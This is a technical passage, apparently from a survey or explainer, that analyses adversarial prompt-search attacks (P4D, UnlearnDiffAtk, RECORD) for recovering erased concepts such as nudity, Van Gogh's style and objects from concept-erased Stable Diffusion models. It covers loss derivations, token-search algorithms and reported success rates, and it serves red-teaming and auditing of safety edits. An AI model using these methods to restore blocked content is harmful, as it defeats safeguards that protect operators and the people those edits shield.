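$$\max_{P^*}\; p_{\theta'}(P^* \mid x_{\text{tgt}})$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the classifier formula by $\exp(-\ell(P^*))$ turns the probability into one over a sum, so maximizing it means minimizing the sum:

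$$p_{\theta'}(P^* \mid x_{\text{tgt}}) = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j \exp\big(\ell(P^*) - \ell(c_j)\big)$$

Two problems remain. Computing the error for every other prompt $c_j$ would take a lot of computing, and it is unclear which other prompts should be on the list. Zhang and colleagues remove the other prompts with Jensen's inequality, which for a convex function such as the exponential says that the value at the midpoint of two numbers is at most the average of the values at the two numbers. Since $\ell(P^*) - \ell(c_j)$ is the midpoint of $2\ell(P^*)$ and $-2\ell(c_j)$,

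$$\exp\big(\ell(P^*) - \ell(c_j)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \exp\big(2\ell(P^*)\big) + \tfrac12 \exp\big(-2\ell(c_j)\big)$$

The last term does not depend on $P^*$, so they drop it. The remaining term grows with $\ell(P^*)$, so minimizing it is the same as minimizing $\ell(P^*)$.

The result is right, but this derivation supports it only weakly. The two sides are equal only if $\ell(P^*) = -\ell(c_j)$, which cannot happen when both errors are positive. In the example, with 1.4 for the odd tokens and 1.9 for "school bus", the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 8.23. Minimizing such a loose upper bound does not necessarily minimize the quantity it bounds.

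Zhang and colleagues add that the simplification is tight if there are only two classes, such as paintings in Van Gogh's style and paintings in any other style. The sum then has two terms. The term for $P^*$ itself is $\exp(0) = 1$, and the other is $\exp(\ell(P^*) - \ell(c_2))$, where $c_2$ is the other class. The sum is therefore smallest exactly when $\ell(P^*)$ is smallest. This argument avoids Jensen's inequality rather than tightening it.

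It also works for more than two classes. With any fixed list of other labels, the sum is

$$S = 1 + K \exp\big(\ell(P^*)\big), \qquad K = \sum_{c_j \neq P^*} \exp\big(-\ell(c_j)\big)$$

$K$ is positive and does not depend on $P^*$, so $S$ increases with $\ell(P^*)$. The prompt with the lowest denoising error is therefore the most probable one, however many other labels there are. In the example, where $K = 0.190$, an error of 2.9 gives $S = 4.46$ and a probability of 22.4%, and an error of 1.4 gives $S = 1.77$ and 56.4%. A thousand more labels would increase $K$ and lower both probabilities, but the second prompt would still be more probable than the first.

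The other labels must stay the same while $P^*$ changes. The conclusion also holds if the labels instead include every prompt the search could try, because the denominator in the classifier formula is then the same for all of them. A label whose wording depended on $P^*$ would need a separate check.

### The training loss with the prompt as the unknown

The objective is now

$$\min_{P^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_{P^*}, t) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

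where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the target image. This is the ordinary training loss with frozen weights and an adjustable prompt. Li and colleagues had suggested a search of this kind near the end of their paper, as a way to classify an image without running the denoiser separately for every class. Textual Inversion minimizes the same loss over a free vector.

The search rewards a prompt for helping to denoise the whole target image, which the name "classifier" can obscure. Because the other labels drop out, a prompt gets no credit for telling a garbage truck from a school bus. Words that fit the road or the sky can also reduce the denoising error, so a target image in which the truck fills most of the frame is probably a better choice than a street scene with a truck in it.

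With equal priors, a random string of tokens is as likely in advance as an English sentence, so nothing in the loss favors readable prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that one can handle unequal priors by adding the logarithm of each label's prior to its score. In a prompt search, the quantity to minimize would then be $\ell(P^*) - \log p(P^*)$, which penalizes unlikely text. A tester could use this version to look for prompts that an ordinary user might write, though the added penalty would make working prompts harder to find.

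A prompt may also lower the denoising error on the target image without making the model generate a truck. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on lists of sensible class names, whereas the search can try vastly more token strings, most of which mean nothing. The tester therefore still has to check the images that the final prompt produces. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that UnlearnDiffAtk needs no external classifier, but this is true only of the search, since they use external classifiers to score the generated images.

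### How Zhang and colleagues set up the search

The search adds a few tokens before the original prompt and leaves the prompt itself unchanged. It adds five for I2P prompts, which tend to be long, and three for painting styles and objects. Zhang and colleagues sample 50 timesteps and run 40 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01. At each iteration, the AdamW optimizer updates the token vectors, and a projection step maps them back to real tokens.

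Zhang and colleagues' description could mean 40 updates that each use all 50 timesteps, or 40 updates at each timestep. Both come to 2,000 gradient computations per prompt, but they are different searches, so an auditor who reports "the standard settings" should also state the number of updates. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) still uses 50 timesteps and 40 iterations, but its nudity test has 95 prompts, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 142, so the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

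The erased models were all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues kept each test prompt's original random seed and guidance scale. For objects, they had GPT-4 write 50 prompts per class and checked that the original model generated the object. They judged objects with a standard ImageNet classifier and nudity with NudeNet, a public detector. For styles, they trained their own image classifier on 129 classes of WikiArt paintings.

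The attack success rate (ASR) for UnlearnDiffAtk is the share of prompts that produce the erased concept, including those that do so without an attack. Chin and colleagues had filtered such prompts out of their P4D tests. Only the part of the ASR above the no-attack rate is due to the search. A higher no-attack rate means that the erasure failed on more prompts before any attack, so it is a sign of lower robustness, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a sign of a model's inherent robustness.

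Their tables also use "P4D" more narrowly than the paper by Chin and colleagues does. It refers to P4D's loss applied to the same kind of short prefix, not to the P4D-N or P4D-K variant. This makes the comparison between the two losses cleaner, but less informative about how P4D performs when used as its developers recommend.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The results date from 2023 and 2024. The figures for the 142 nudity prompts from I2P, in percentages of prompts, are:

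| Erased model | No attack | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42 | 69.71 | 76.05 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.03 | 97.89 | 97.89 |
| SLD-MAX | 33.10 | 77.46 | 82.39 |

For ESD, these percentages correspond to 29 prompts with no attack, 99 with P4D and 108 with UnlearnDiffAtk. ESD had blocked 113 of the 142 prompts, and UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity for 79 of those, or 70%. This 70% is the figure to compare with a P4D result on filtered prompts, though the prompts and the number of images per prompt still differ. Forget-Me-Not's 97.89% is very little evidence of the attack's strength, because 125 of the 142 prompts produced nudity without an attack.

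Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESD is more robust than the other two methods on these I2P tests. Their nudity results support this, but their violence results don't. On 756 violence prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 80.82% of the time against ESD and only 62.57% against SLD-MAX. SLD-MAX was also slightly more robust on illegal activity, where the attack succeeded 82.81% of the time against it and 85.01% against ESD. Chin and colleagues found that safety guidance hampers the search when it stays on, which may have helped SLD here, but we can't tell from these results.

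For Van Gogh's style, each test used 50 prompts. A prompt counts as a success in the top-1 rate if the style classifier ranks Van Gogh first, and in the top-3 rate if it ranks him among the first three.

| Erased model | No attack, top-1 | No attack, top-3 | P4D, top-1 | P4D, top-3 | UnlearnDiffAtk, top-1 | UnlearnDiffAtk, top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 16 | 30 | 78 | 32 | 76 |
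| Forget-Me-Not | 10 | 32 | 54 | 90 | 56 | 90 |
| Concept Ablation | 12 | 52 | 68 | 94 | 77 | 92 |
| UCE | 62 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 100 |

ESD looks fairly robust by the top-1 rate and weak by the top-3 rate. Zhang and colleagues included the top-3 rate because they looked at the images and found the top-1 rate too strict. Some images resembled Van Gogh's work even though the classifier didn't rank him first. The top-3 rate can be too lenient. Concept Ablation scored 52% on it without any attack, and some of those images may just have been paintings with visible brushwork. A published figure for a style means little without the rule used to calculate it and the no-attack rate under the same rule.

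The paper's text reports a top-3 rate above 80% for UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD, but its table gives 76%. If each of the 50 prompts counts once, every percentage must be even, so the 77% listed for Concept Ablation is probably a misprint for 76% or 78%.

UCE reached 62% without an attack, so this copy of the model had barely lost the style. Zhang and colleagues left UCE out of the nudity test because they could not reproduce its developers' results there.

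They ran the object tests on four classes, again with 50 prompts each. A tench is a freshwater fish.

| Object | ESD, no attack | ESD, P4D | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | Forget-Me-Not, no attack | Forget-Me-Not, P4D | Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14 | 56 | 60 | 52 | 98 | 96 |
| Parachute | 4 | 48 | 54 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| Tench | 2 | 28 | 36 | 42 | 96 | 100 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 98 | 98 |

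Adding three tokens made Forget-Me-Not draw the erased object for nearly every prompt. ESD resisted the attack much better, especially for the garbage truck, which the attack recovered for only 11 more prompts than the unchanged wording did.

The 24% is not evidence that ESD had mostly removed garbage trucks from the model, because the search could change only three tokens. Like P4D-K, it had to keep the rest of the prompt, which presumably named the truck and so kept triggering the edit. The parachute results also suggest how much a short prefix can miss. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the parachute for 54% of prompts on ESD, while the free vectors of Pham and colleagues produced parachutes in 94.2% of images. The gap is large, but it is only a rough guide because the two tests differ in more than the search.

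### Where the target image comes from

In the main tests, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the target images. Those images might have been unusually easy for the erased version of the same model to denoise, so the tests don't establish whether UnlearnDiffAtk works without the original model. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the attack on ESD with target images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The erased model was still based on version 1.4.

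| Source of target images | Nudity | Van Gogh, top-1 | Van Gogh, top-3 | Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.05 | 32 | 76 | 60 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 73.94 | 34 | 82 | 60 |

The nudity rate fell by three prompts out of 142, and the top-3 rate for Van Gogh rose by three out of 50. These results don't suggest that the images had to come from the original model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried pictures from the internet. According to their conference poster, a randomly chosen picture works if it is relevant to the erased concept, even if it doesn't match the test prompt. They call the success rate competitive, but show example images and give no number. The Stable Diffusion 2.1 result is better evidence that outside images work for an auditor who has only the erased model. Trying several photos per concept would still be sensible, because an odd angle or a busy background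 could make the search fail for reasons unrelated to the erasure.

The finished prompts depend on the base model more than the target images do. Zhang and colleagues optimized nudity prompts against ESD, then ran them on unedited models. The prompts produced nudity in 90.27% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 55% on version 2.1 and 42.48% on version 2.0. Version 2.0's filtered training images explain part of the drop. Without rates for the unchanged prompts on the newer models, it is hard to tell how much the added tokens contributed.

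## Choosing between the two objectives

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both run the erased model on a noisy version of a target image and adjust the prompt until the model's noise prediction is close to a reference. In P4D the reference is the original model's prediction, and in UnlearnDiffAtk it is the noise the tester added. Under ideal conditions both losses have the same best prompt. In practice they can rank the same prompts in opposite order, and published comparisons disagree about which one finds more working prompts.

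### How the two losses relate

For one noisy latent $z_t$, write $\epsilon$ for the true noise, $r = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_P, t)$ for the original model's prediction and $e = \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_{P^*}, t)$ for the erased model's. Only $e$ depends on the candidate prompt $P^*$. Adding and subtracting $r$ inside the squared error gives

$$\lVert \epsilon - e \rVert^2 = \lVert \epsilon - r \rVert^2 + \lVert r - e \rVert^2 + 2\,\langle \epsilon - r,\; r - e \rangle$$

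The left side is UnlearnDiffAtk's loss. On the right, the first term is the original model's denoising error, which does not depend on $P^*$, and the second is P4D's loss. The angle brackets in the last term mean multiplying the two arrays entry by entry and adding up the results. If this term averages to zero, the two losses differ only by a constant and have the same best prompt.

It does average to zero if the original model is an ideal denoiser and the target images come from the concept's own distribution. Different pictures with different noise can produce the same noisy latent, so even an ideal denoiser can't recover the exact noise. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the noise arrays that could lie behind $z_t$, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the original model predicts exactly this average for the prompt $P$, and the tester draws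 target images from the same distribution of pictures. For any given latent, $\epsilon - r$ then averages to zero, while $r - e$ stays the same, because neither prediction depends on which noise array was the real one. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - e \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r - e \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

The two losses can favor different prompts. Suppose the noise is a single number whose true value is 1.0, and the original model predicts 0.9. If the erased model predicts 0.9 with prompt A and 1.0 with prompt B, matching the original model's prediction favors A, while matching the true noise favors B.

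| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the original model's prediction | 0 | 0.01 |
| Squared distance to the true noise of 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Average squared distance if the true noise is 1.0 or 0.8, with equal probability | 0.01 | 0.02 |

P4D's loss ranks candidate A first, and UnlearnDiffAtk's ranks candidate B first. The ideal conditions hold again in the last row. There, the same latent could come from noise of 1.0 or 0.8, so the correct average is 0.9, and candidate A also has the lower true-noise loss. Each loss in that row exceeds P4D's loss for the same candidate by the constant, 0.01.

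### Why the conditions fail in practice

Both tools normally search with a single target image. With the image fixed, each noisy latent can come from only one noise array, so the true-noise loss does not average over possible noise arrays. It therefore also rewards words that fit the background, such as "red chair" when the image shows a French horn on a red chair. The original model gets information about the image only from the noisy latent and the prompt $P$. At high noise levels, its prediction therefore corresponds to a blurry average of horn pictures, whereas the true noise still corresponds to the specific horn and chair in the target image.

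Using more target images helps, but images generated by the original model don't quite match the distribution it learned in training, because guidance shifts them. Photos from the internet may differ from that distribution in other ways.

The original model also makes errors, and P4D's loss favors prompts that reproduce them. This is often harmless in an audit. For example, the original model still draws French horns well enough, and an erased model that shares most of its weights can probably make the same errors. The problem is bigger for an obscure painter whom the original model never learned to imitate properly. Chin and colleagues avoided such cases by keeping only prompts for which the original model produced the concept.

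Even under ideal conditions, the two searches would not behave identically, because each update uses only a few noise draws. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $e$ with respect to the prompt's vectors. The gradients are

$$g_{\text{true noise}} = -2J^\top(\epsilon - e), \qquad g_{\text{matching}} = -2J^\top(r - e)$$

The gradients of the two objectives differ by $-2J^\top(\epsilon - r)$, which averages to zero but is rarely zero on any one draw. Matching the original model gives the same gradient on average with less random variation, which should matter most with a batch size of 1, as in P4D. The advantage shrinks as the tester averages over more noise draws.

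### Two comparisons that disagree

Chin and colleagues tested a baseline called PEZ-PInv (PEZ prompt inversion). It adds noise to a picture that the original model generated, then searches for a prompt with which the erased model predicts that noise. Its loss is essentially the same as UnlearnDiffAtk's. Another baseline, PEZ-Orig, searches for the prompt closest to the picture according to CLIP, without using the erased model. The figures are percentages of the filtered nudity prompts, none of which worked before the attack.

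| Protected model | PEZ-Orig | PEZ-PInv | P4D-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.47 | 26.59 | 50.65 |
| SLD-MAX | 24.51 | 22.06 | 25.67 |
| SLD-STRONG | 28.57 | 22.32 | 34.03 |
| Negative prompt | 20.57 | 12.44 | 25.44 |

On ESD, P4D-N found almost twice as many working prompts as PEZ-PInv. Chin and colleagues attribute this to P4D's use of information from both models, whereas PEZ-PInv uses only the erased model. That isn't quite accurate, since PEZ-PInv's target pictures come from the original model, but P4D does get more information from that model.

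P4D and PEZ-PInv may differ in more than their losses. P4D also chooses its final prompt by comparing images, which could account for much of its lead, because a search with a poor loss can still pass through a good prompt. Chin and colleagues give PEZ-PInv's loss but not its prompt length, number of updates or rule for choosing the final prompt. PEZ-PInv also did worse than PEZ-Orig on all three models that rely on guidance, perhaps because the safety guidance hampered its search as it hampered P4D's. The ESD row is therefore more useful for comparing the losses.

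Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with UnlearnDiffAtk slightly ahead of P4D's loss on ESD's nudity prompts. In their appendix they varied the length of the prefix that both searches add to the original prompt. The figures are success rates in percent:

| Tokens added | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D's loss | 70.42 | 71.13 | 69.71 | 70.42 | 71.13 | 65.49 | 73.24 |
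| UnlearnDiffAtk | 71.13 | 73.24 | 76.05 | 74.65 | 71.13 | 73.94 | 74.65 |

UnlearnDiffAtk was never behind, but its average lead was only about five prompts out of 142. The five-token prefix in the main experiment happened to give the second-largest gap. Lengthening the prefix from eight tokens to nine changed the result for P4D's loss by 11 prompts, so a lead of one or two prompts means little. The gap also fell to a single prompt when Zhang and colleagues put the added tokens after the original prompt instead of before it.

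Neither loss was consistently better on the larger test sets, which contained 756 violence prompts and 727 prompts about illegal activity. Each set was tested on three erased models, and each loss did better in three of the six comparisons, always by less than two percentage points.

This test may also be too easy to show a difference between the losses. Random text, with 40 tries per prompt, reached 57.75% on the nudity set, compared with 20.42% for the unchanged prompts. A search that uses no loss could therefore achieve much of what either loss-guided search did.

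The two groups' results may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues kept the original wording, so most of the description was already in place and the new tokens mainly had to counteract the edit. P4D-N starts from random tokens and has to rebuild the description, so the original model's response to $P$ could be much more useful in that case. This would explain a large gap in one test and almost none in the other, but neither group varied the wording and the loss separately to check.

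### The comparison on embeddings

An appendix to *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that introduced RECORD, compares the two losses more cleanly. It tests them on embeddings, the continuous vectors of a soft prompt, so the result does not depend on how a search turns vectors into real tokens. The test used 100 images. It optimized 500 embeddings from random starts and generated one image from each embedding.

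The two losses did about equally well for Van Gogh's style, but their results sometimes differed greatly for objects. The table gives the percentage of the 500 images that contained the object. ScissorHands erases a concept by resetting the weights most closely tied to it and then retraining the model, and SPM does so by adding small trained adapters.

| Object and erased model | True noise | Original model's prediction |
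|---|---|---|
| Church, ESD | 95.6 | 100 |
| Church, ScissorHands | 22.8 | 64.6 |
| Garbage truck, ScissorHands | 18.0 | 3.8 |
| Parachute, SPM | 73.6 | 46.6 |

The choice of objective hardly affects an audit of ESD, since either figure shows that the model can still draw churches. It matters more for ScissorHands, where an auditor who used only the true noise would have found a church in fewer than a quarter of the images and might have concluded that the erasure mostly worked. Matching the original model raised the rate to almost two thirds.

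The order reversed for garbage trucks on the same erasure method, where the matching loss produced 19 trucks in 500 images and the true-noise loss produced 90. These gaps are too large to come from random variation alone, which would usually make two samples of 500 differ by about three percentage points or less. They might still change with different target images or another run of the erasure. The derivation doesn't predict which loss will work better for a given object, and knowing the erasure method evidently isn't enough to predict it either.

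*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* calls the original model's predictions "a more informative surrogate" than random noise, which fits the lower variation in the gradient. RECORD's token search uses these predictions by default, but the paper describes the gain as marginal and suggests switching to the true noise to save running time or to avoid needing the original model. "Marginal" is a reasonable description of the overall results, but for churches on ScissorHands the choice of loss nearly tripled the success rate.

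### Which loss to use

A developer auditing an edit of their own model has the original and can start with the matching loss. This loss is most useful when the search discards the original wording or when each update uses only a few noise draws. It is also easier to interpret, because a value of zero means that the erased model makes the same prediction as the original. The true-noise loss stays above zero even for a perfect prompt, by an amount that varies with the picture and the noise level.

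The true-noise loss is the practical choice when the original model is unavailable, draws the concept badly or has a different architecture. Zhang and colleagues' results don't suggest that it produces a weaker attack when the search only adds a few tokens to an existing prompt. An auditor who uses this loss should average it over several target images and many noise draws.

Running a search with each loss is worthwhile if the original model is available and the result matters. An auditor who had tried only one loss on ScissorHands would have badly underestimated how well the attack recovers either churches or garbage trucks. Comparing several erased models this way requires both searches on each model. Within one search, recording both losses for every candidate prompt adds little computation, because the erased model's prediction is the same in each and only the reference changes. If one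 loss keeps falling while the other rises, the search may be fitting the background of the target image or the original model's errors, and the auditor can check the generated images to see whether the concept is coming back.

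## Searching over words or over embeddings

The gradient of any loss a tester picks describes how to adjust a vector, but a prompt is a list of tokens. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, each with a fixed embedding of 768 numbers. It turns the embeddings of a whole prompt into the text vectors $c$ that the denoiser receives. A gradient step usually moves an embedding to a point that matches no token's embedding.

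Trying every combination of tokens is infeasible, since even a five-token prefix has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possibilities. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD all use the gradient to guide which tokens they try. They differ mainly in where they compute it and how much they rely on it.

### Why rounding the best vector often fails

The obvious method is to optimize free vectors first and replace each one with the nearest token at the end. The trouble is that the loss can change a lot between a vector and its nearest token. A made-up example with a one-token prompt, a vocabulary of three tokens and embeddings of a single number shows this:

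| Token | Embedding | Loss | Slope of the loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| sky | 0 | 3.0 | −2 |
| boat | 1 | 2.5 | +1 |
| lamp | 3 | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose the loss dips between "sky" and "boat", to a low of 2.33 at 0.67. Gradient descent from "sky" settles there. The nearest token is "boat", with a loss of 2.5, and the search never reaches "lamp", which has a much lower loss than either.

### How P4D snaps vectors to tokens

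P4D takes its search from PEZ, the prompt-tuning method that it builds on. It keeps one free vector $e_i$ for every token it may change, and each update has three steps. It finds the vocabulary embedding $\hat e_i$ nearest to each $e_i$. It then runs the erased model on those real embeddings and computes the loss and its gradient there. Finally, it applies that gradient to the free vectors, with a learning rate $\gamma$:

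$$e_i \leftarrow e_i - \gamma\, \nabla_{\hat e_i} \mathcal{L}$$

In this formula, PEZ deliberately computes the gradient at one point and applies it at another. A small movement of $e_i$ usually leaves the nearest token unchanged, so the true derivative of the snapping step is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary gradient descent would never move $e_i$. PEZ instead passes the gradient through the snapping step unchanged, a method called a straight-through estimator. The free vectors accumulate small updates until one of them is closer to a different token.

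In the example, the free vector starts at 0.25 and the learning rate is 0.1. The nearest token is "sky", whose slope of −2 moves the vector to 0.45 and then to 0.65. Now "boat" is nearest, and its slope of +1 moves the vector back to 0.55 and then to 0.45, where "sky" is nearest again. The search alternates between these two tokens and never reaches "lamp".

A real search is less likely to repeat itself so regularly, because P4D draws new noise for each update and can change all of its tokens at once. But an update doesn't guarantee that the latest prompt is better than earlier ones, so P4D chooses the final prompt by separately comparing generated images.

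Snapped embeddings are vocabulary embeddings, which are inputs to the text encoder, so a reimplementation has to pass them through the encoder before the denoiser. Chin and colleagues omit this step when they write their loss. When the search ends, a tokenizer turns the chosen tokens into text, but typing that text does not always give back the same tokens. For example, "para" and "chute" can join into "parachute", which the tokenizer may read as a single token, and that token may be the name the edit blocks. An auditor who claims that a prompt can be typed should convert it to text and back to tokens before generating the test images. This also applies to prompts from the other two searches.

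### How UnlearnDiffAtk moves through the vocabulary

UnlearnDiffAtk uses projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the closest point that satisfies some constraint. In attacks on image classifiers, the constraint usually keeps the altered image close to the original. The right constraint for text is less obvious, and published descriptions differ on which one UnlearnDiffAtk uses. Zhang and colleagues write that the projection maps token embeddings to discrete text. According to *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the attack optimizes a probability distribution over tokens and projects it onto the probability simplex, the set of lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

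The second description is probably closer to what the tool does. Zhang and colleagues say their projection resembles the one in TextGrad (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), an attack on language models. TextGrad replaces the choice between words with continuous weights, optimizes the weights, and samples words from them. The first description, taken literally, would also make a poor search. Each step would start from a real token, and if the step was too small to end closer to a different token, the projection would undo it. In the example, the search would go from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0 forever.

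In the simplex version, each adjustable position has a weight $p_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted average of their embeddings $E_v$:

$$e = \sum_v p_v E_v, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_v} = \langle g, E_v \rangle$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the blended embedding $e$. One backward pass gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the optimizer raises the weights of low-scoring tokens relative to the others. The weights then no longer add up to 1, so the projection subtracts the same number $\tau$ from each and sets any negative result to zero, where $\tau$ is the value that makes the total 1 again. For instance, weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0, with $\tau = 0.1$. Repeated projections tend to leave only a few candidate tokens with nonzero weight.

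A blend can have a lower loss than any of the tokens in it. In the example, a weight of one third on "sky" and two thirds on "boat" gives an embedding of 0.67, where the loss is lowest, but the final prompt has to use one token or the other. An auditor should therefore judge the search only by images generated from the final tokens. A low loss on the blended embedding is a soft-prompt result, even if every token in the blend is a real word.

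### How RECORD replaces one token at a time

RECORD never leaves the vocabulary. It starts from a list of tokens, goes through the positions, and treats each position as a small search of its own:

1. Put 64 random tokens in the position, one after another, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. For each of them, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding in that position, and average the 64 gradients to get $\bar g$.
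2. Score every token in the vocabulary by $\langle \bar g, E_v \rangle$. A low score means that the token lies in the direction in which the loss tends to fall.
3. Put each of the 64 best-scoring tokens in the position and compute the actual loss.
4. Keep the best of them if it beats the current prompt. Otherwise, leave the position as it was.

The score comes from a linear approximation, in which replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ changes the loss by roughly $\langle g, E_v - E_u \rangle$. The $E_u$ term is the same for every candidate, so ranking them only requires $\langle g, E_v \rangle$. The simplex search uses the same product, but its optimizer acts on the scores directly, whereas RECORD uses them to shortlist tokens, which it then tests.

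Averaging the gradient over random tokens also helps, because a gradient computed at the current token describes only its immediate surroundings, and all the other tokens are some distance away. In the example, the slope at "boat" is +1, which points towards "sky", a worse token. The average slope over all three tokens is −1/3, which ranks "lamp" first and "boat" second. Testing those two gives losses of 1.0 and 2.5, so the search picks "lamp". One could test all three tokens here, but in the real vocabulary the shortlist covers about 0.13% of the tokens, and a good token outside it goes untested.

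Step 3 removes the error from the linear approximation, but the measured loss still depends on the noise. All the candidates and the current prompt therefore need the same noisy latents, as in the diffusion classifier.

RECORD accepts a replacement only if it lowers the loss, so its loss never rises as long as the noisy latents stay fixed. P4D's updates lack this guarantee. However, RECORD's search can get stuck. For example, if an obscure painter's name takes two tokens and neither lowers the loss without the other, RECORD cannot assemble the name unless one of them is already in the prompt. P4D can change both at once, though only by luck. Running RECORD from several random starts partly addresses the problem.

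### Where to put the added tokens, and how many

When a search keeps the original wording, the attacker also has to choose where to add the new tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on ESD with the 142 nudity prompts, using their own loss and P4D's. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Position of the added tokens | P4D's loss | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 69.71 | 76.05 |
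| In the middle | 63.38 | 68.31 |
| After the prompt | 66.20 | 66.90 |

They also tried spreading the tokens through the prompt at equal intervals, much as P4D-K does, and the prefix worked best of the four positions. For UnlearnDiffAtk, the prefix recovered 26 more prompts than random text did on the same set and the suffix 13 more, so moving the tokens from the front to the end halved the attack's gain over random text.

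The text encoder is a likely explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's encoder, in which each token's output vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A prefix can therefore change the vectors of every word in the original prompt. A suffix can only add its own vectors and change those that follow it, such as the end marker's, so the vectors of the words that trigger the edit reach the denoiser unchanged.

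If this explanation were complete, tokens in the middle should do better than tokens at the end. They did better by two prompts with UnlearnDiffAtk, but worse by four with P4D's loss. These differences are too small to be strong evidence for or against the explanation. The main experiments also used a prefix, so the other search settings may have suited that position best.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer additions generally work better, but that excessive length makes the optimization unstable. Their results only weakly support the benefit of length, since UnlearnDiffAtk peaked at five tokens and did no better with seven than with three. A perfect search should hardly ever do worse with more tokens, because it could fill the extra positions with tokens that have little effect. The dip at seven is therefore more likely due to a weakness of the search, or chance, than to the erased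 model resisting longer prompts.

A long prefix can also cut off the end of the prompt. CLIP's text encoder accepts 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker. If the original prompt nearly fills the other 75, adding a prefix pushes its last words past the limit, and they never reach the model. The missing words may then affect the result as well, so an auditor working with long I2P prompts should count the tokens before attributing the result to the prefix.

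### How the searches compare at 64 tokens

*On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* compares P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD, with 64 tokens for each search. It tests every search on each erased model with 50 prompts, ten images per prompt and the same classifier. For Van Gogh's style on ESD, P4D succeeded on 6.6% of the 500 images, UnlearnDiffAtk on 5.4% and RECORD on 64.0%.

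The gap is too large to be due to chance, even though the 500 images are not independent trials, since images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where each prompt either always works or never does, 64.0% would mean that 32 of 50 prompts succeeded. The standard error would then be about seven percentage points, and RECORD would still be far ahead.

The size of the lead is less certain. In its developers' own test, UnlearnDiffAtk reached a top-1 rate of 32% on ESD with its usual three-token prefix. Its 5.4% here comes from a much longer search, scored over several starting noises, so it doesn't show the best the tool can do. P4D also normally uses far fewer than 64 tokens.

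A longer prompt creates a problem for P4D that may explain part of the gap. P4D updates all 64 free vectors from the same noisy gradient, and any number of tokens can change in one update, even though the gradient for each vector is computed as if the other tokens stay fixed. RECORD changes one token and measures the result before moving to the next, so a longer prompt gives it more positions to improve without making any single decision harder. The test does not isolate this effect because the searches also differ in other ways.

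RECORD's advantage also has limits. On models edited with ScissorHands, all three word searches failed to bring back the erased objects, but the same paper's test with free vectors brought back churches in almost two thirds of images. The three searches share a vocabulary and use closely related losses, so their failures are not independent evidence that the objects are gone.

Because the RECORD paper exists in more than one version, anyone who quotes a figure from it should say which version they used.

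### Why soft prompts failed in one test and succeeded in another

Optimizing a soft prompt avoids the problem of searching over discrete tokens, because the search can follow the gradient and keep whatever vectors it reaches. A user can't type these vectors into an ordinary prompt box, but someone with the model's weights can feed them in directly. A soft prompt is also tied to one text encoder, which Chin and colleagues give as a reason to prefer hard prompts, since those can be passed from one model to another.

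Every hard prompt is also a soft prompt whose vectors equal real token embeddings. With the same number of tokens, the lowest loss over free vectors therefore can't be higher than the lowest loss over words, so soft prompts should be at least as effective. But in Chin and colleagues' tests on ESD, soft prompts recovered nudity for only 13.32% of the test prompts, compared with 50.65% for P4D-N's hard prompts. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports success rates of about 99% from optimizing embeddings.

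The 13.32% therefore reflects either a search that didn't find good vectors or a loss that poorly predicted the finished picture. It can't reflect a limit on what soft prompts can do. The scoring rules don't explain the low rate, since P4D's three-image rule is more generous than the RECORD test, which scores each image separately. The choice of concept may explain some of the gap between 13.32% and 99%, because the RECORD tests used objects and a painting style rather than nudity, but it doesn't explain why soft prompts did worse than hard ones on P4D's own test set.

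The number of target images is a more promising explanation. P4D matches one image per search, and 16 free vectors contain 12,288 adjustable numbers. That is enough to fit the details of one image at the noise levels sampled during the search, without finding vectors that steer the model well when it starts from pure noise. Real tokens can't be tuned so finely. The embedding test for RECORD used 100 images, and fitting the details of one image lowers the loss less when the loss covers many.

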